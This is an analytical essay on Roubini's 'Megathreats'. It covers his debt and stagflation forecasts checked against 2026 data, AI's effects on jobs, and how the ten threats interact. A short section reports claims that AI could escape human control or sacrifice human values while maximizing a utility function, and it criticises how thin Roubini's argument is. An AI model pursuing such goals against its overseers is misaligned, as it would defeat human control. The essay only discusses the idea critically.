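# Nouriel Roubini's "Megathreats" (2022) and the place of artificial intelligence among its ten threats

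## What the book argues: ten threats and a coming debt crisis

*Megathreats* (2022), by the economist Nouriel Roubini, describes ten dangers that he thinks could end the long period of relative peace and prosperity that followed the Second World War. He defines a megathreat as a severe danger that builds slowly, can do wide damage and makes other such dangers worse. Most of the ten are economic, and his central forecast is a debt crisis combined with high inflation and recession. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the subject of one chapter, the eighth.

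Roubini earned his doctorate at Harvard, taught at Yale and then at New York University, and worked for the White House Council of Economic Advisers and the US Treasury from 1998 to 2000. He recounts this career in a December 2022 podcast interview, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on ‘megathreats,’ ‘polycrises,’ and ‘doom loops’ with Nouriel Roubini*. In 2006 he warned a conference at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) of a coming financial crisis, and few people took him seriously. Wall Street nicknamed him "Dr. Doom" for such warnings, though he prefers "Dr. Realist".

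The book came out on 18 October 2022. Its first ten chapters take one threat each, in the order that Forward Observer's *Megathreats Book Summary* follows:

1. Households, companies and governments have borrowed more than they can repay, which prepares what Roubini calls "the mother of all debt crises".
2. Bailouts keep failing borrowers alive and encourage others to take larger risks.
3. Populations are ageing, so fewer workers must pay for pensions and health care that governments have promised but not funded.
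4. Central banks keep money too cheap for too long, and they treat each bust with more of the cheap money that caused it.
5. High inflation returns together with weak growth and high unemployment, a combination that economists call stagflation.
6. The dollar loses some of its standing as the world's main reserve currency, and the financial system becomes less stable.
7. Trade, investment and migration across borders go into reverse, which Roubini calls deglobalization.
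8. AI takes over most jobs and leaves the gains with the people who own the machines.
9. The United States and China enter a new cold war that could become a real one, with Taiwan as a likely flashpoint.
10. Climate change makes parts of the planet uninhabitable, and it brings more pandemics by driving animals closer to people.

Chapter 11 describes a future in which these trends continue unchecked, and Chapter 12 describes a better one. Michael Chui, who interviewed Roubini for McKinsey, counted Chapter 12 at 1.6% of the book's pages. Roubini replied that each of the ten main chapters also discusses remedies. In the epilogue, he judges the bad future more likely.

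Roubini thinks of the threats as a ten-by-ten matrix in which each affects all the others. He compares them with the years from 1914 to 1945, when a world war, an influenza pandemic, a depression, trade wars and fascism followed one another. On this view, the calm he remembers from his youth was the exception. In his essay *The Age of Megathreats*, he recalls that nobody worried about AI then either, because research had stalled in a long "AI winter".

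### The path to a debt crisis

The first six chapters mostly describe six parts of a single process rather than six separate dangers. The process depends on the difference between how much a borrower owes and how much the borrower must pay each year. After the financial crisis of 2008, central banks held their interest rates near zero and bought bonds to keep long-term rates down. Debts grew, but the yearly payments on them stayed low, and insolvent borrowers, whom Roubini calls zombies, could keep replacing old loans with new ones. Governments and central banks rescued them in 2008 and again in 2020.

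Both rescues were possible because the shocks of those years first cut demand more than supply. With prices flat or falling, a central bank could create money without causing much inflation. A supply shock, such as an oil shortage or a broken supply chain, raises prices and cuts output at the same time, so a central bank that wants to stop the inflation has to raise interest rates while the economy is already slowing. In *We're Heading for a Stagflationary Crisis Unlike Anything We've Ever Seen*, an essay adapted from the book, Roubini (2022) argues that the world reached this point in 2022.

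A heavily indebted household or company then earns less because of the recession, while its house or shares lose value and its loans cost more to refinance. Some borrowers are more vulnerable than others with the same total debt, because they have funded long-term commitments with short-term loans, owe dollars while earning another currency, or have little capital of their own to absorb a loss.

When enough borrowers stop paying, their lenders get into trouble. The state takes over the losses, so private debt becomes public debt. But banks hold much of that public debt, so doubts about whether the government can repay it weaken the banks it has just rescued. Roubini calls this a doom loop, and the euro area went through one in the years after 2009.

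The central bank now has two bad options. It can keep rates high and watch bankruptcies spread, or it can cut rates and let inflation reduce the real value of debts. Roubini doubted that central banks would keep rates high. Either way, he expected stagflation and mass debt distress to arrive together, which he named the Great Stagflationary Debt Crisis. He sees no good precedent for it. There was stagflation in the 1970s, but debts were low, and Roubini points out in *The Looming Stagflationary Debt Crisis* that unexpected inflation even shrank them. In the debt crisis after 2008, low inflation left central banks free to help.

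Roubini is alarmed by how much debt has grown. By his count, private and public debt together came to less than 100% of world GDP in the 1970s, 200% in 1999 and 350% in 2021, with advanced economies at 420%. At 350%, each extra percentage point on the average interest rate eventually adds 3.5% of GDP to the world's yearly interest bill, compared with 2% at the 1999 level. The harm comes from borrowers who cannot pay, since the interest itself goes to lenders and leaves the world as a whole no poorer.

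Governments also have implicit debt, such as promises of future pensions and health care that they have not funded and do not count in official debt. Roubini cites a 2012 estimate of $211 trillion for the United States alone, and a funding gap of 14 times GDP. Comparing these figures with ordinary debt requires some caution, because a legislature can raise the retirement age or trim a benefit, even if doing so is politically difficult, but it cannot rewrite the terms of a bond without defaulting.

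The crisis will last only if inflation does, and Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine could not guarantee lasting inflation. Roubini therefore lists eleven slower forces that raise the cost of production or lower potential growth. Several push up wages, as workforces age, rich countries admit fewer migrants, and governments answer anger about inequality with policies that strengthen workers' bargaining power. A larger group comes from the break-up of the world economy. Countries put up trade barriers, companies move factories from cheap places to safe ones, the United States and China cut their ties, conflicts interrupt supplies of food and energy, and American sanctions push other states away from the dollar. As an example of the cost, Roubini notes that a country that bans Chinese 5G equipment pays about twice as much for the Western alternative. The remaining forces, climate change, pandemics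 and cyberattacks, disrupt production directly.

The count of eleven is generous because some of the items overlap. Trade barriers, the return of factories from abroad and the split between the United States and China are largely one development, and a war over Taiwan would set off most of the geopolitical items at once. In the McKinsey interview, Roubini named only one force that has historically worked in the opposite direction, technological innovation.

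### The forecast against the record

In October 2022 Roubini expected a recession in the United States and other advanced economies by the end of that year. In December he thought a severe recession was likely in 2023. According to The Irish Times' review of the book, he also suggested that shares, then down about 20%, could fall by closer to 50%. The United States did not have a recession in either year, and shares fell by far less than half.

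A year after the book came out, Roubini conceded in *Our Megathreatened Age* (2023) that inflation had fallen around the world and that the shocks from the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and China's lockdowns were fading. He still held that a "Great Stagflation" had begun, because inflation in rich countries remained well above the 2% target and the slower-moving forces had grown worse.

Roubini wrote in 2022 that if Iran crossed the nuclear-weapons threshold, Israel or the United States would probably strike it and cause a massive oil shock. War with Iran did bring an oil shock in 2026. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF expects oil to average about $96 a barrel in 2026, nearly 41% more than in 2025. Geng and Liu (2026), in *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, report that the IMF estimates the disruption of shipping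 through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, could take 0.9 percentage points off world growth. The economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar face contractions of more than a tenth.

This large supply shock hit a world with high debts and high interest rates, close to the situation Roubini had described. The IMF puts world growth at 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and inflation at 4.7%, up from 4.1%. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) had already found that global disinflation had stalled. Growth and inflation both moved the way Roubini's theory implies, but the result is a slowdown and nothing like the 1970s.

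The reasons for the mildness matter for his argument. According to Hou (2026), *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, the IMF's explanation is that shippers found other routes, buyers drew down stocks, governments helped with energy bills, and economies need less energy for each unit of output than they did decades ago. Heavy investment in AI also supported demand. The IMF treats this investment as a boost to spending for now and leaves open whether higher productivity will follow. It also warns that stocks have run down and that the other sources of relief have limits. Growth is also more concentrated, with 32 countries now accounting for 95% of the world's growth, compared with 54 in the April forecast.

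Roubini writes on his website, in *Warned of “Megathreats” and a Secular Boom*, that the book's predictions "have clearly materialized". That claim depends largely on how he defines stagflation. On that page it means inflation above target and growth below potential. In the 2022 essay it meant high inflation alongside stagnation or outright recession, and in the book he predicted something worse than the 1970s. A country with 3% inflation and slightly disappointing growth can meet the newer definition, though few people who lived through 1980 would call that stagflation. By the stricter 2022 definition, the forecast has so far failed for the advanced economies as a group, which the IMF expects to grow by 2.1% in 2026.

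The record on debt is more mixed. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of banks and other financial firms, puts total world debt at more than $365 trillion in the first half of 2026, or 311% of GDP. Martin Wolf (2026), in *هل يغرق العالم حقاً في بحر الديون؟*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times column, notes that the ratio peaked at 337% in late 2021 and then dropped 27 points by the end of 2023. It fell because inflation raised GDP in money terms while the old debts stayed the same size, not because the world paid them off. For example, if debt starts at 337% of GDP and stays unchanged while higher prices and output raise GDP by 8%, the ratio falls to 312%.

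Roubini had described this way out of debt in 2022 as an "inflation tax", but he expected it to happen after central banks had stopped fighting inflation. The outcome was better than he expected, because one burst of inflation cut the debt ratio and central banks still raised rates. The IIF calls the improvement falsely reassuring, and it has a point, because another such cut would require another unexpected burst of inflation.

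Published figures for global debt differ partly because they cover different borrowers. IANS's *Global debt nears post-war record* (2026) reports an IMF statement that puts global debt at nearly 100% of GDP, the highest since the Second World War, but that figure covers only governments. Roubini's figure of 350% for 2021 also includes households, companies and financial institutions. The IIF's figure late that year was 337%, and the difference probably reflects later revisions to the estimates of debt and GDP. No official total includes implicit debt.

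The rising cost of interest is the part of Roubini's mechanism that has held up best. Wolf reports that interest payments by the governments of advanced economies rose by 1.5 percentage points between December 2021 and August 2026, to 3.3% of GDP. The average borrowing cost of the G7 governments is at its highest since mid-2008, according to Zhao in *全球债务规模扩张增速腰斩，G7利息支出升至2008年来新高*, and interest costs keep growing even though new borrowing has slowed, because governments replace old low-interest bonds with higher-interest ones only as the old ones mature. A rise in rates therefore takes years to reach the budget in full, which fits Roubini's expectation of a slow-motion crisis.

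Expensive debt has not become unpayable on any large scale. Sri Lanka and Ghana defaulted in 2022, but no general wave of defaults followed. Developing countries' external debt grew by 5.5% in 2025 to a record $9.4 trillion, according to the World Bank's *Developing Countries’ External Debt Surges to Record $9.4 Trillion* (2026), and their access to international finance improved, though borrowing did not get cheaper. Emerging-market governments are selling international bonds at a record pace in 2026, which suggests that lenders do not fear mass default. The World Bank worries instead that debt payments in the poorest countries will squeeze out spending on people. The IIF is now more concerned about the governments of rich countries than about companies or emerging markets, so the zombie firms prominent in Roubini's account have not been the weak point.

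Wolf concludes that the big economies are losing room for manoeuvre, though disaster is not imminent. He recalls economist Rudiger Dornbusch's remark that crises take longer to arrive than anyone expects and then move faster. Roubini could say the same in his defence. He placed the Great Stagflationary Debt Crisis in the coming decade, as Publishers Weekly's *Megathreats* review noted, so nobody can call that part of the forecast wrong before the early 2030s.

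### Bernstein's objection

A forecast that stays open for ten years is hard to refute, and the investment writer William Bernstein thinks this reflects a deeper fault in Roubini's reasoning. Bernstein's review for Advisor Perspectives draws on *Expert Political Judgment*, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that most experts predict badly. A better method is to start from the base rate, meaning how often such events have happened, and adjust it modestly for present circumstances. Bernstein's example is pandemics. Major ones have come about once a century and lesser ones about once a decade, so a careful forecaster would hesitate to predict a nearly continuous series of them just because climate change and air travel make a good story.

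According to Bernstein, Roubini piles up supporting arguments and rarely asks what might prove him wrong. The stagflation chapter lists eleven causes and no factors that might counteract them. Bernstein adds that forecasters of doom and experts the media favour did especially poorly in Tetlock's research, and Roubini is both. But he says Roubini avoids one common failing, seeing the whole world through a single theory.

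The complaint about the eleven causes looks stronger now than it did in 2022. Roubini knew that technology could counteract them, since he named it as soon as an interviewer gave him the chance, but he gave it little weight in the forecast. Four years later, investment in a new technology was one of the main things keeping the world economy growing through an oil shock. Energy efficiency and companies' ability to reroute trade were also missing from the list.

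The charge that Roubini ignores base rates is less fair, because he used one in the essay adapted from the book. He wrote that in the previous 60 years, whenever American inflation was above 5% and unemployment below 5%, the Federal Reserve's attempts to bring inflation down had ended in a hard landing. Tetlock recommends this kind of evidence, but it misled Roubini. There were only a handful of such episodes in those 60 years, and most occurred when the economy depended far more on oil.

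Bernstein also doubts that the world has become so much more dangerous. The decades Roubini remembers as calm include October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba. Bernstein also brings up Roubini's record as an investor. In June 2009 Roubini told a newspaper that he was 95% in cash, and from then until the end of October 2022 the S&P 500 index of American shares rose by 449%. One remark is thin evidence about a career, but it does show the gains an investor could miss by staying pessimistic after a crisis has passed. Bernstein rates Roubini highly on debt and monetary policy and calls his treatment of implicit debt superb. He thinks Roubini is weakest outside macroeconomics, including in the chapter on AI.

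Roubini's defenders can point to his prediction of the 2008 crisis and to praise from readers who know the subject. Wolf's endorsement, "Forewarned is forearmed. Read and pay attention", appears on the book's page at its publisher, Hachette UK. It is a reason to take the warning seriously, but not evidence of how likely the crisis is. The 2008 prediction counts for more. About two years ahead, when Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, saw little risk, Roubini singled out the American housing market and explained how its collapse would spread through the banks. The 2022 forecast is much less specific. Its possible triggers include a stock market crash, a jump in inflation, another pandemic, corporate defaults, a fall in house prices, a geopolitical shock and the collapse of a large economy such as Italy's. At least one of these is likely to happen over ten years, whether or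 not the theory behind the forecast is right.

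## How the book expects AI to destroy jobs

In the AI chapter, Roubini argues that AI will be the first machine to destroy more jobs than it creates. Horizons magazine published the argument in summer 2023 in *The AI Threat*, an "edited and adapted excerpt" from the book.

Roubini fears technological unemployment, John Maynard Keynes's 1930 term for the job loss that occurs when employers learn to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes expected it to be temporary, and Roubini thinks he was largely right until now, because displaced workers always had other jobs to move to. Farm workers moved to factories, and when factories needed fewer people, services hired them. Roubini borrows a comparison from the economist Wassily Leontief, who likened workers to the horses that engines replaced. Unlike horses, people could still find work once machines outmatched their strength,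 because the good service jobs depended on brains, but Roubini thinks AI is now making human minds replaceable too.

Roubini says AI first took over routine jobs, then cognitive jobs made up of steps that a machine can learn, and has now begun on creative ones. His main example of machine creativity is move 37 in the second game of Go that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts could not understand the move at first, but it turned out to be brilliant. He also mentions a computer that composes music and programs that translate and write text. He concludes that workers have "nowhere to hide".

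New industries could still provide jobs for displaced workers, but Roubini expects those industries to employ few people. In late 2021 Meta, the owner of Facebook, had a market value of $942 billion and about 60,000 employees, or roughly $15.7 million per employee. Ford had a market value of $77 billion and 186,000 employees, or roughly $0.4 million per employee. The comparison is weaker than it looks because market value reflects the profits that investors expect, and a company can be very profitable with a small staff while people find work elsewhere in the economy. Farm workers who lost their jobs to tractors mostly did not move into making tractors, and in Roubini's own account of history, the new jobs appeared in services.

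He ends by writing that he does not foresee new jobs replacing the old ones: "This revolution looks terminal."

### The case for new jobs

Roubini gives some space to economists who disagree. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in their 2014 book *The Second Machine Age*, expected technology to create jobs that nobody had yet imagined, just as nobody foresaw data-processing jobs when farm work began to disappear. Roubini calls this a fair question but answers that the new jobs of the past needed human brains, and that people have now lost their monopoly on knowledge. Inventing new jobs will not help, he argues, if an algorithm can learn them as easily as a person can.

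This is the best argument in the chapter, but it holds only if AI can do nearly all work both better and more cheaply than people. If people still do some tasks better, or customers want a person to do them, spending on those tasks can grow as everything else gets cheaper. Even if AI is better at everything, people may still have work as long as computing power is scarce, because AI's owners will use it where it earns the most. In either case, the remaining work may not pay well.

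David Autor, an economist at MIT, cites cash machines as a case where automation did not have the expected result. They reduced the need for bank tellers, but banks opened more branches and gave the tellers more productive work. If machines cut the staff of each branch by a third, a bank that increases its number of branches by half employs as many tellers as before. Whether automation destroys jobs in a trade therefore depends on how much demand grows when costs fall.

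Roubini never explains why AI could not have the same effect. Instead, he turns to the writers Daniel Susskind and Martin Ford, who expect demand for human work to dwindle. He also mentions two machines that failed, but they do not change his argument. Walmart got rid of its inventory robots in 2020 because people could scan shelves more simply. When a burger-flipping robot could not keep up with demand, the restaurant chain CaliBurger retired it and hired more people, but later tried a newer model.

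Autor worries more about the quality of jobs than their number, and Roubini partly agrees: "There will be jobs for people, but who will want them?" In the chapter, Roubini moves between this forecast and one of mass unemployment without choosing. If AI leaves people with bad jobs, the damage should appear mainly in wages, while mass unemployment should appear in the number of people working.

### What the studies measured

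The chapter's most striking number comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), a study by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne of which American occupations computers could take over. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, marking one as automatable only if they thought a computer could do every task in it. They then described 702 occupations using nine ratings from a US Labor Department database. The ratings covered the work they considered hardest for machines: handling objects in awkward settings, thinking creatively and dealing with other people.

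A statistical model learned from the 70 labels how the ratings related to automatability. It gave each occupation a score, f, and turned the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero means a probability of one half, and higher scores bring the probability closer to one. Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its probability was above 70%. These occupations employed 47% of American workers in 2010, or about 65 million people.

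To check the model, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the rest. It scored 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test could measure how consistently the researchers had judged the occupations, but not whether they were right, because nobody had yet automated most of the jobs.

Roubini accurately reports the 47% figure as the share of jobs "highly vulnerable to substitution by computer capital in the near future". But in his next sentence he recalls that 25% of Americans were out of work in the Great Depression, and a reader could easily take the 47% for a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne were estimating what might become technically possible over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two", and they write that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated".

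Several things can keep an exposed job from disappearing. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *Robots and Jobs*, point out that a firm will automate only if the machine costs less than the worker, and that wages may fall in response to the threat of automation. Other industries may also hire displaced workers. People with the same job title often do different work. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite a study by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, who accounted for these differences and estimated that only about 9% of jobs in rich countries were at risk.

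The 47% figure also fits poorly with Roubini's claim that no creative worker is safe from AI. Frey and Osborne rated most creative, scientific and managerial jobs as low risk, and found that risk fell as wages and education rose. They expected computers to replace drivers, office clerks and factory workers first. AI has improved since 2013, but Roubini would need a newer estimate to base his claim on that improvement.

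In his review for Advisor Perspectives, Bernstein objects that Roubini's main source for the figure was a series of 2016 articles in The Economist, which treated it sceptically. He adds that "soon" had still not arrived nine years after the study. The first complaint is fair, since Roubini repeated the number without The Economist's doubts. In the second, Bernstein treats the number as a prediction of job losses, which it was not. Even the technical forecast had up to eleven years left when he wrote.

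The other important study measured jobs that machines had actually taken. Industrial robots spread quickly in the United States between 1990 and 2007, but unevenly, because some places had more car and electronics factories than others. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets with high and low exposure to robots. To avoid mistaking the decline of an American industry for an effect of robots, they used robot adoption in the same industries in Europe to predict where American robots would go. They then added up the effects across the country with an economic model that included both the workers displaced by robots and the extra demand for labour when robots make goods cheaper.

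Roubini writes that one more robot per thousand workers reduces employment by 0.2% and wages by 0.5%. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a wage loss of 0.42% in the final version of their study, *Robots and Jobs* (2020). The 0.5% figure appears in their 2017 working paper, alongside a larger employment effect of 0.34 percentage points, so Roubini seems to have combined the two versions. The employment figure is also a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the share of the whole population that is employed, which is somewhat more than 0.2% of jobs. It amounts to about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot.

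These are small slips, and the finding supports part of Roubini's case. Robots reduced employment across the economy, even after accounting for the benefits of cheaper goods. But the study covers machines that weld, paint and move things, so it concerns the replacement of physical labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no similar harm from other information technology, and they left open whether AI would raise or lower the demand for labour. By their estimate, even a fourfold increase in the world's robots would have lowered the share of Americans with jobs by only about one percentage point.

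### Jobs since 2022

Roubini judged AI's abilities more accurately than its effect on employment. ChatGPT appeared about six weeks after the book, and AI has since entered work that Frey and Osborne considered safe, including that of mathematicians, whom they gave as an example of people protected by their originality. In December 2026 Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as the mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Claude wrote that share of the code the company added that month, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work.

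OpenAI (2026) estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents, working without help, completed only 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An employer who must check every result and redo about half of them still needs staff.

Mass unemployment has not followed. The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The low rate makes the labour market look stronger than it was. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and unemployment fell only because people left the workforce, which shrank by a million over the year. Even so, counting that whole million as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6%. Some of the weakness may have nothing to do with AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)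 cites high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers' caution. Construction and manufacturing added jobs, and Rainey says heavy investment in AI helped manufacturing.

Layoffs that companies blame on AI are also few. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 of them from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, out of more than a million layoffs in an ordinary month. The count is rough because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it when it did cause cuts.

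Layoff counts leave out people whom companies never hire. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This appears to fit Roubini's argument, with white-collar jobs shrinking first, though other jobs have more than made up the loss. The 1.5 million estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, and the institute names AI only as a possible cause.

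The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, whose optimism Roubini disputed, and his co-authors Chandar and Chen. The paper uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and compares employment in November 2022 with June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

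This gap arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people, while the number they let go changed little. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Where AI mainly helps workers, employment has been flat or rising. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at reproducing knowledge that people have written down than knowledge they acquire through practice. If so, Roubini's division between muscle and mind is too broad, because much mental work depends on experience.

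AI may not have caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and exposed and less exposed jobs had begun to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology companies. AI probably contributes to the gap, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

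Studies disagree about how AI has affected pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies had adjusted hiring but not base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo covering 321 occupations, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations that used AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid quarter of workers did worse, while top earners showed no significant change. This pattern would fit Roubini's forecast of bad jobs better than his forecast of no jobs. Edlich and Slok's averages cover workers of all ages, which may explain why they missed the fall in hiring of young workers, but not why the two studies disagree about pay.

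Roubini gives no date by which most workers will become irrelevant, so four years of data cannot refute him. Other forecasters expect a hard transition but enough jobs after it. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey study, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. About 11 million workers may still have to change occupations, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Much of the growth would be in health care, construction and management, and most of the growing jobs require a credential.

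### Loss of control and the singularity

Roubini also claims in the chapter that machines could escape human control and make humanity obsolete. He connects this with the singularity, the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and technological growth becomes uncontrollable. His argument about jobs does not depend on the singularity, because he expects jobs to disappear before then.

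Roubini comes closest to an argument when he quotes the legal scholar Matthew Scherer on systems that maximize a utility function. Such a system gives every outcome a score and chooses the action it expects to score highest. If the formula leaves out something that people value, the system will sacrifice it whenever doing so raises the score. He recognizes this, writing that robots "may pose a threat by doing what they are supposed to do". But his examples are a robot that crushed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in 2015, another death at a Michigan car plant, and a self-driving Uber that killed a woman while its back-up driver was streaming a television show. These were industrial and traffic accidents, and none involved a machine that pursued a goal too well.

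For the rest, Roubini relies on the opinions of famous people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ranks AI with asteroid strikes and nuclear war, the physicist Stephen Hawking feared that it "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk worries about an AI ruler that resembles Caligula more than Marcus Aurelius. Roubini does not explain why a very intelligent system would want something that people do not, why its makers would fail to notice, or how it would gain enough power to resist them. Bostrom discusses these questions at length in *Superintelligence*, but Roubini takes only his conclusion. Bernstein complained that Roubini relied on newspapers and magazines when writing about AI. This weakness matters most here because the argument depends almost entirely on reasoning that the quotations leave out.

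The book's only date for the singularity comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, who told Roubini that it was five major innovations and about twenty years away, which would put it in the early 2040s. Experts have been badly wrong about this before. In 1970, as Frey and Osborne recall, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that a machine would match the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Hassabis had far more progress to go on, and his estimate looks less bold in 2026 than it did in 2022, but Roubini does not name the five innovations, so readers cannot check how many remain.

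## Where AI ranks and how it connects to the other threats

Roubini does not rank his ten threats, but most of the indirect evidence suggests that he considers AI a smaller threat than debt. Five chapters deal with debt, money and prices, and one deals with AI. Chapter counts are weak evidence, though, because Roubini is a macroeconomist and has more to write about his own field.

Roubini did not name AI when Michael Chui of the McKinsey Global Institute asked him in December 2022 which threat worried him most. He named stagflation and a debt crisis in the short run, and war among great powers and climate change in the longer run. He left AI out although he mentioned ChatGPT, released about two weeks earlier, later in the same interview, when he warned students that technology could take their jobs.

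Roubini ends the AI chapter similarly, writing that Earth "may be lucky to reach" the singularity and asking whether a pandemic, climate change, debt or a war between the United States and China will strike first. This puts AI last in time, but not in potential harm. Publishers Weekly called AI "perhaps direst of all" because it could make humankind obsolete. Latin America recovered from its 1980s debt crisis after a lost decade, but humans might never recover from becoming obsolete. A proper comparison of debt crises and AI would also need an estimate of how likely each is, and Roubini gives no probability for the singularity.

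Roubini returned to the question in 2024, after a World Economic Forum meeting in Davos where AI had been a main topic. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity* that the world "is dominated far more by human stupidity than by AI". The Guardian's headline for the essay begins *Is AI Really the Biggest Threat*, and Roubini's answer is roughly no. He uses stupidity to explain why governments fail to deal with the ten threats. Governments that mismanage debt and climate change will probably mismanage AI too, so his argument is also a reason to fear AI. He lists deepfakes, election manipulation, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted cyberattacks among its dangers.

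Roubini complained mainly that AI had so impressed people at Davos that they ignored most of the other megathreats. He treats fashions there as a guide to what will not happen. Cryptocurrency, for example, was fashionable there from 2019 to 2021, just before it crashed.

### From lost wages to household debt

If each of the ten threats affects all the others, there are 90 one-way links, and 18 of them involve AI. Roubini explains only a few, and gives the most detail on how AI affects household debt.

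AI increases inequality by raising the incomes of people who own the machines or have rare skills and lowering the incomes of most others. Poorer households spend nearly everything they earn, while rich ones save more. If $100 of income moves from a worker who would spend $95 of it to an owner who would spend $60, total spending falls by $35. Businesses then sell less and cut more jobs, which reduces spending again. Roubini illustrates this problem, called underconsumption, with a story he admits may never have happened. Henry Ford asks the union leader Walter Reuther how robots will pay union dues, and Reuther asks how Ford will get the robots to buy his cars.

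Workers who earn less may take on more debt to keep up their spending. Roubini expects the same trouble for many poorer countries, which would lose jobs to AI while most of the gains went to parts of North America, Europe and China.

His evidence for the first step mostly predates modern AI. He cites the share of American income going to the top 0.1%, which more than tripled between 1981 and 2017, and the pay of chief executives, which rose from 28 times an average worker's to 376 times by 2000. These figures show how much inequality can grow, but AI had little to do with either increase. The recent wage losses that Edlich and Slok found among the lowest-paid workers are more relevant.

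Whether total spending falls depends on what the rich do with their savings. If they pay for new data centres, the money reaches builders and equipment makers, and total demand need not fall. Demand falls short only when people want to save more than companies want to invest, which was hardly the case during the AI investment boom of 2026. Banks also have little reason to lend to people who have permanently lost their jobs, so household debt would probably grow most in the early years, while people still had work and expected their pay to recover.

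The economist Huang Yiping of Peking University describes a milder version of this process. *黄益平对话罗伯特·鲁宾：AI将加剧供需失衡，政策应未雨绸缪* (Qi, 2026) reports that Huang compared AI with the "Engels' pause" of the first Industrial Revolution, when technology improved long before workers' incomes clearly rose. He thinks a similar pause could widen the gap between what economies produce and what people can afford. Unlike Roubini, he expects wages to catch up eventually.

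### Ageing, migration and trade

An ageing population gives companies a reason to automate. The Japanese chain FamilyMart planned 1,000 fully automated shops by the end of 2024, partly because it could not find enough workers. In the Chinese city of Foshan, the appliance maker Midea replaced the people on an assembly line with robots as the country's working population shrank.

Automation should in turn ease the effects of ageing, because machines can do the work that there are too few young people to do. Roubini worries more about who will pay for pensions. In a passage published by Fortune, he writes that as "robots proliferate, advanced economies employ fewer workers who must support growing ranks of retirees" (Roubini, 2022). A country could still produce enough for its retirees, but the government would have to collect the money for pensions from someone other than workers.

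AI also weakens two common remedies for an ageing population. Immigrants can add to growth and tax revenue, but according to Forward Observer's summary, Roubini thinks they will do less to close the gap as robots and AI reduce the need for workers. Governments could instead raise the retirement age, but Roubini objected on Bloomberg television that AI and robots would replace a large part of the workforce within 20 or 25 years.

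This is hard to reconcile with his account of inflation, in which ageing and limits on migration push up wages by making workers scarce. A country cannot have too few workers and too few jobs for long. The labour shortage might come before the job losses, or care homes might struggle to hire while offices dismiss staff, but Roubini does not work out which. If AI destroys as many jobs as he expects, ageing and migration limits will raise prices much less.

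Roubini also blames technology for far more job losses than trade, citing a McKinsey estimate that globalization caused about 20% of the jobs lost in the United States. Tariffs that bring a factory home cannot bring back the jobs that robots now do there. Voters may demand tariffs anyway, since a foreign competitor is easier to blame than a machine. Roubini (2023) expected inequality and technological unemployment to strengthen extremists on the right and the left. AI could therefore speed up deglobalization even though trade caused few of the job losses. The economist Richard Baldwin, whom Roubini also cites, expects some of the anger to be directed at the machines, and fears violence.

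### The rivalry between the United States and China

Roubini suggests at the end of the AI chapter that whoever controls AI "may become the dominant world superpower". If both governments believe this, even wrongly, each has a reason to build AI faster and share less of it, which deepens the rivalry that made them hurry.

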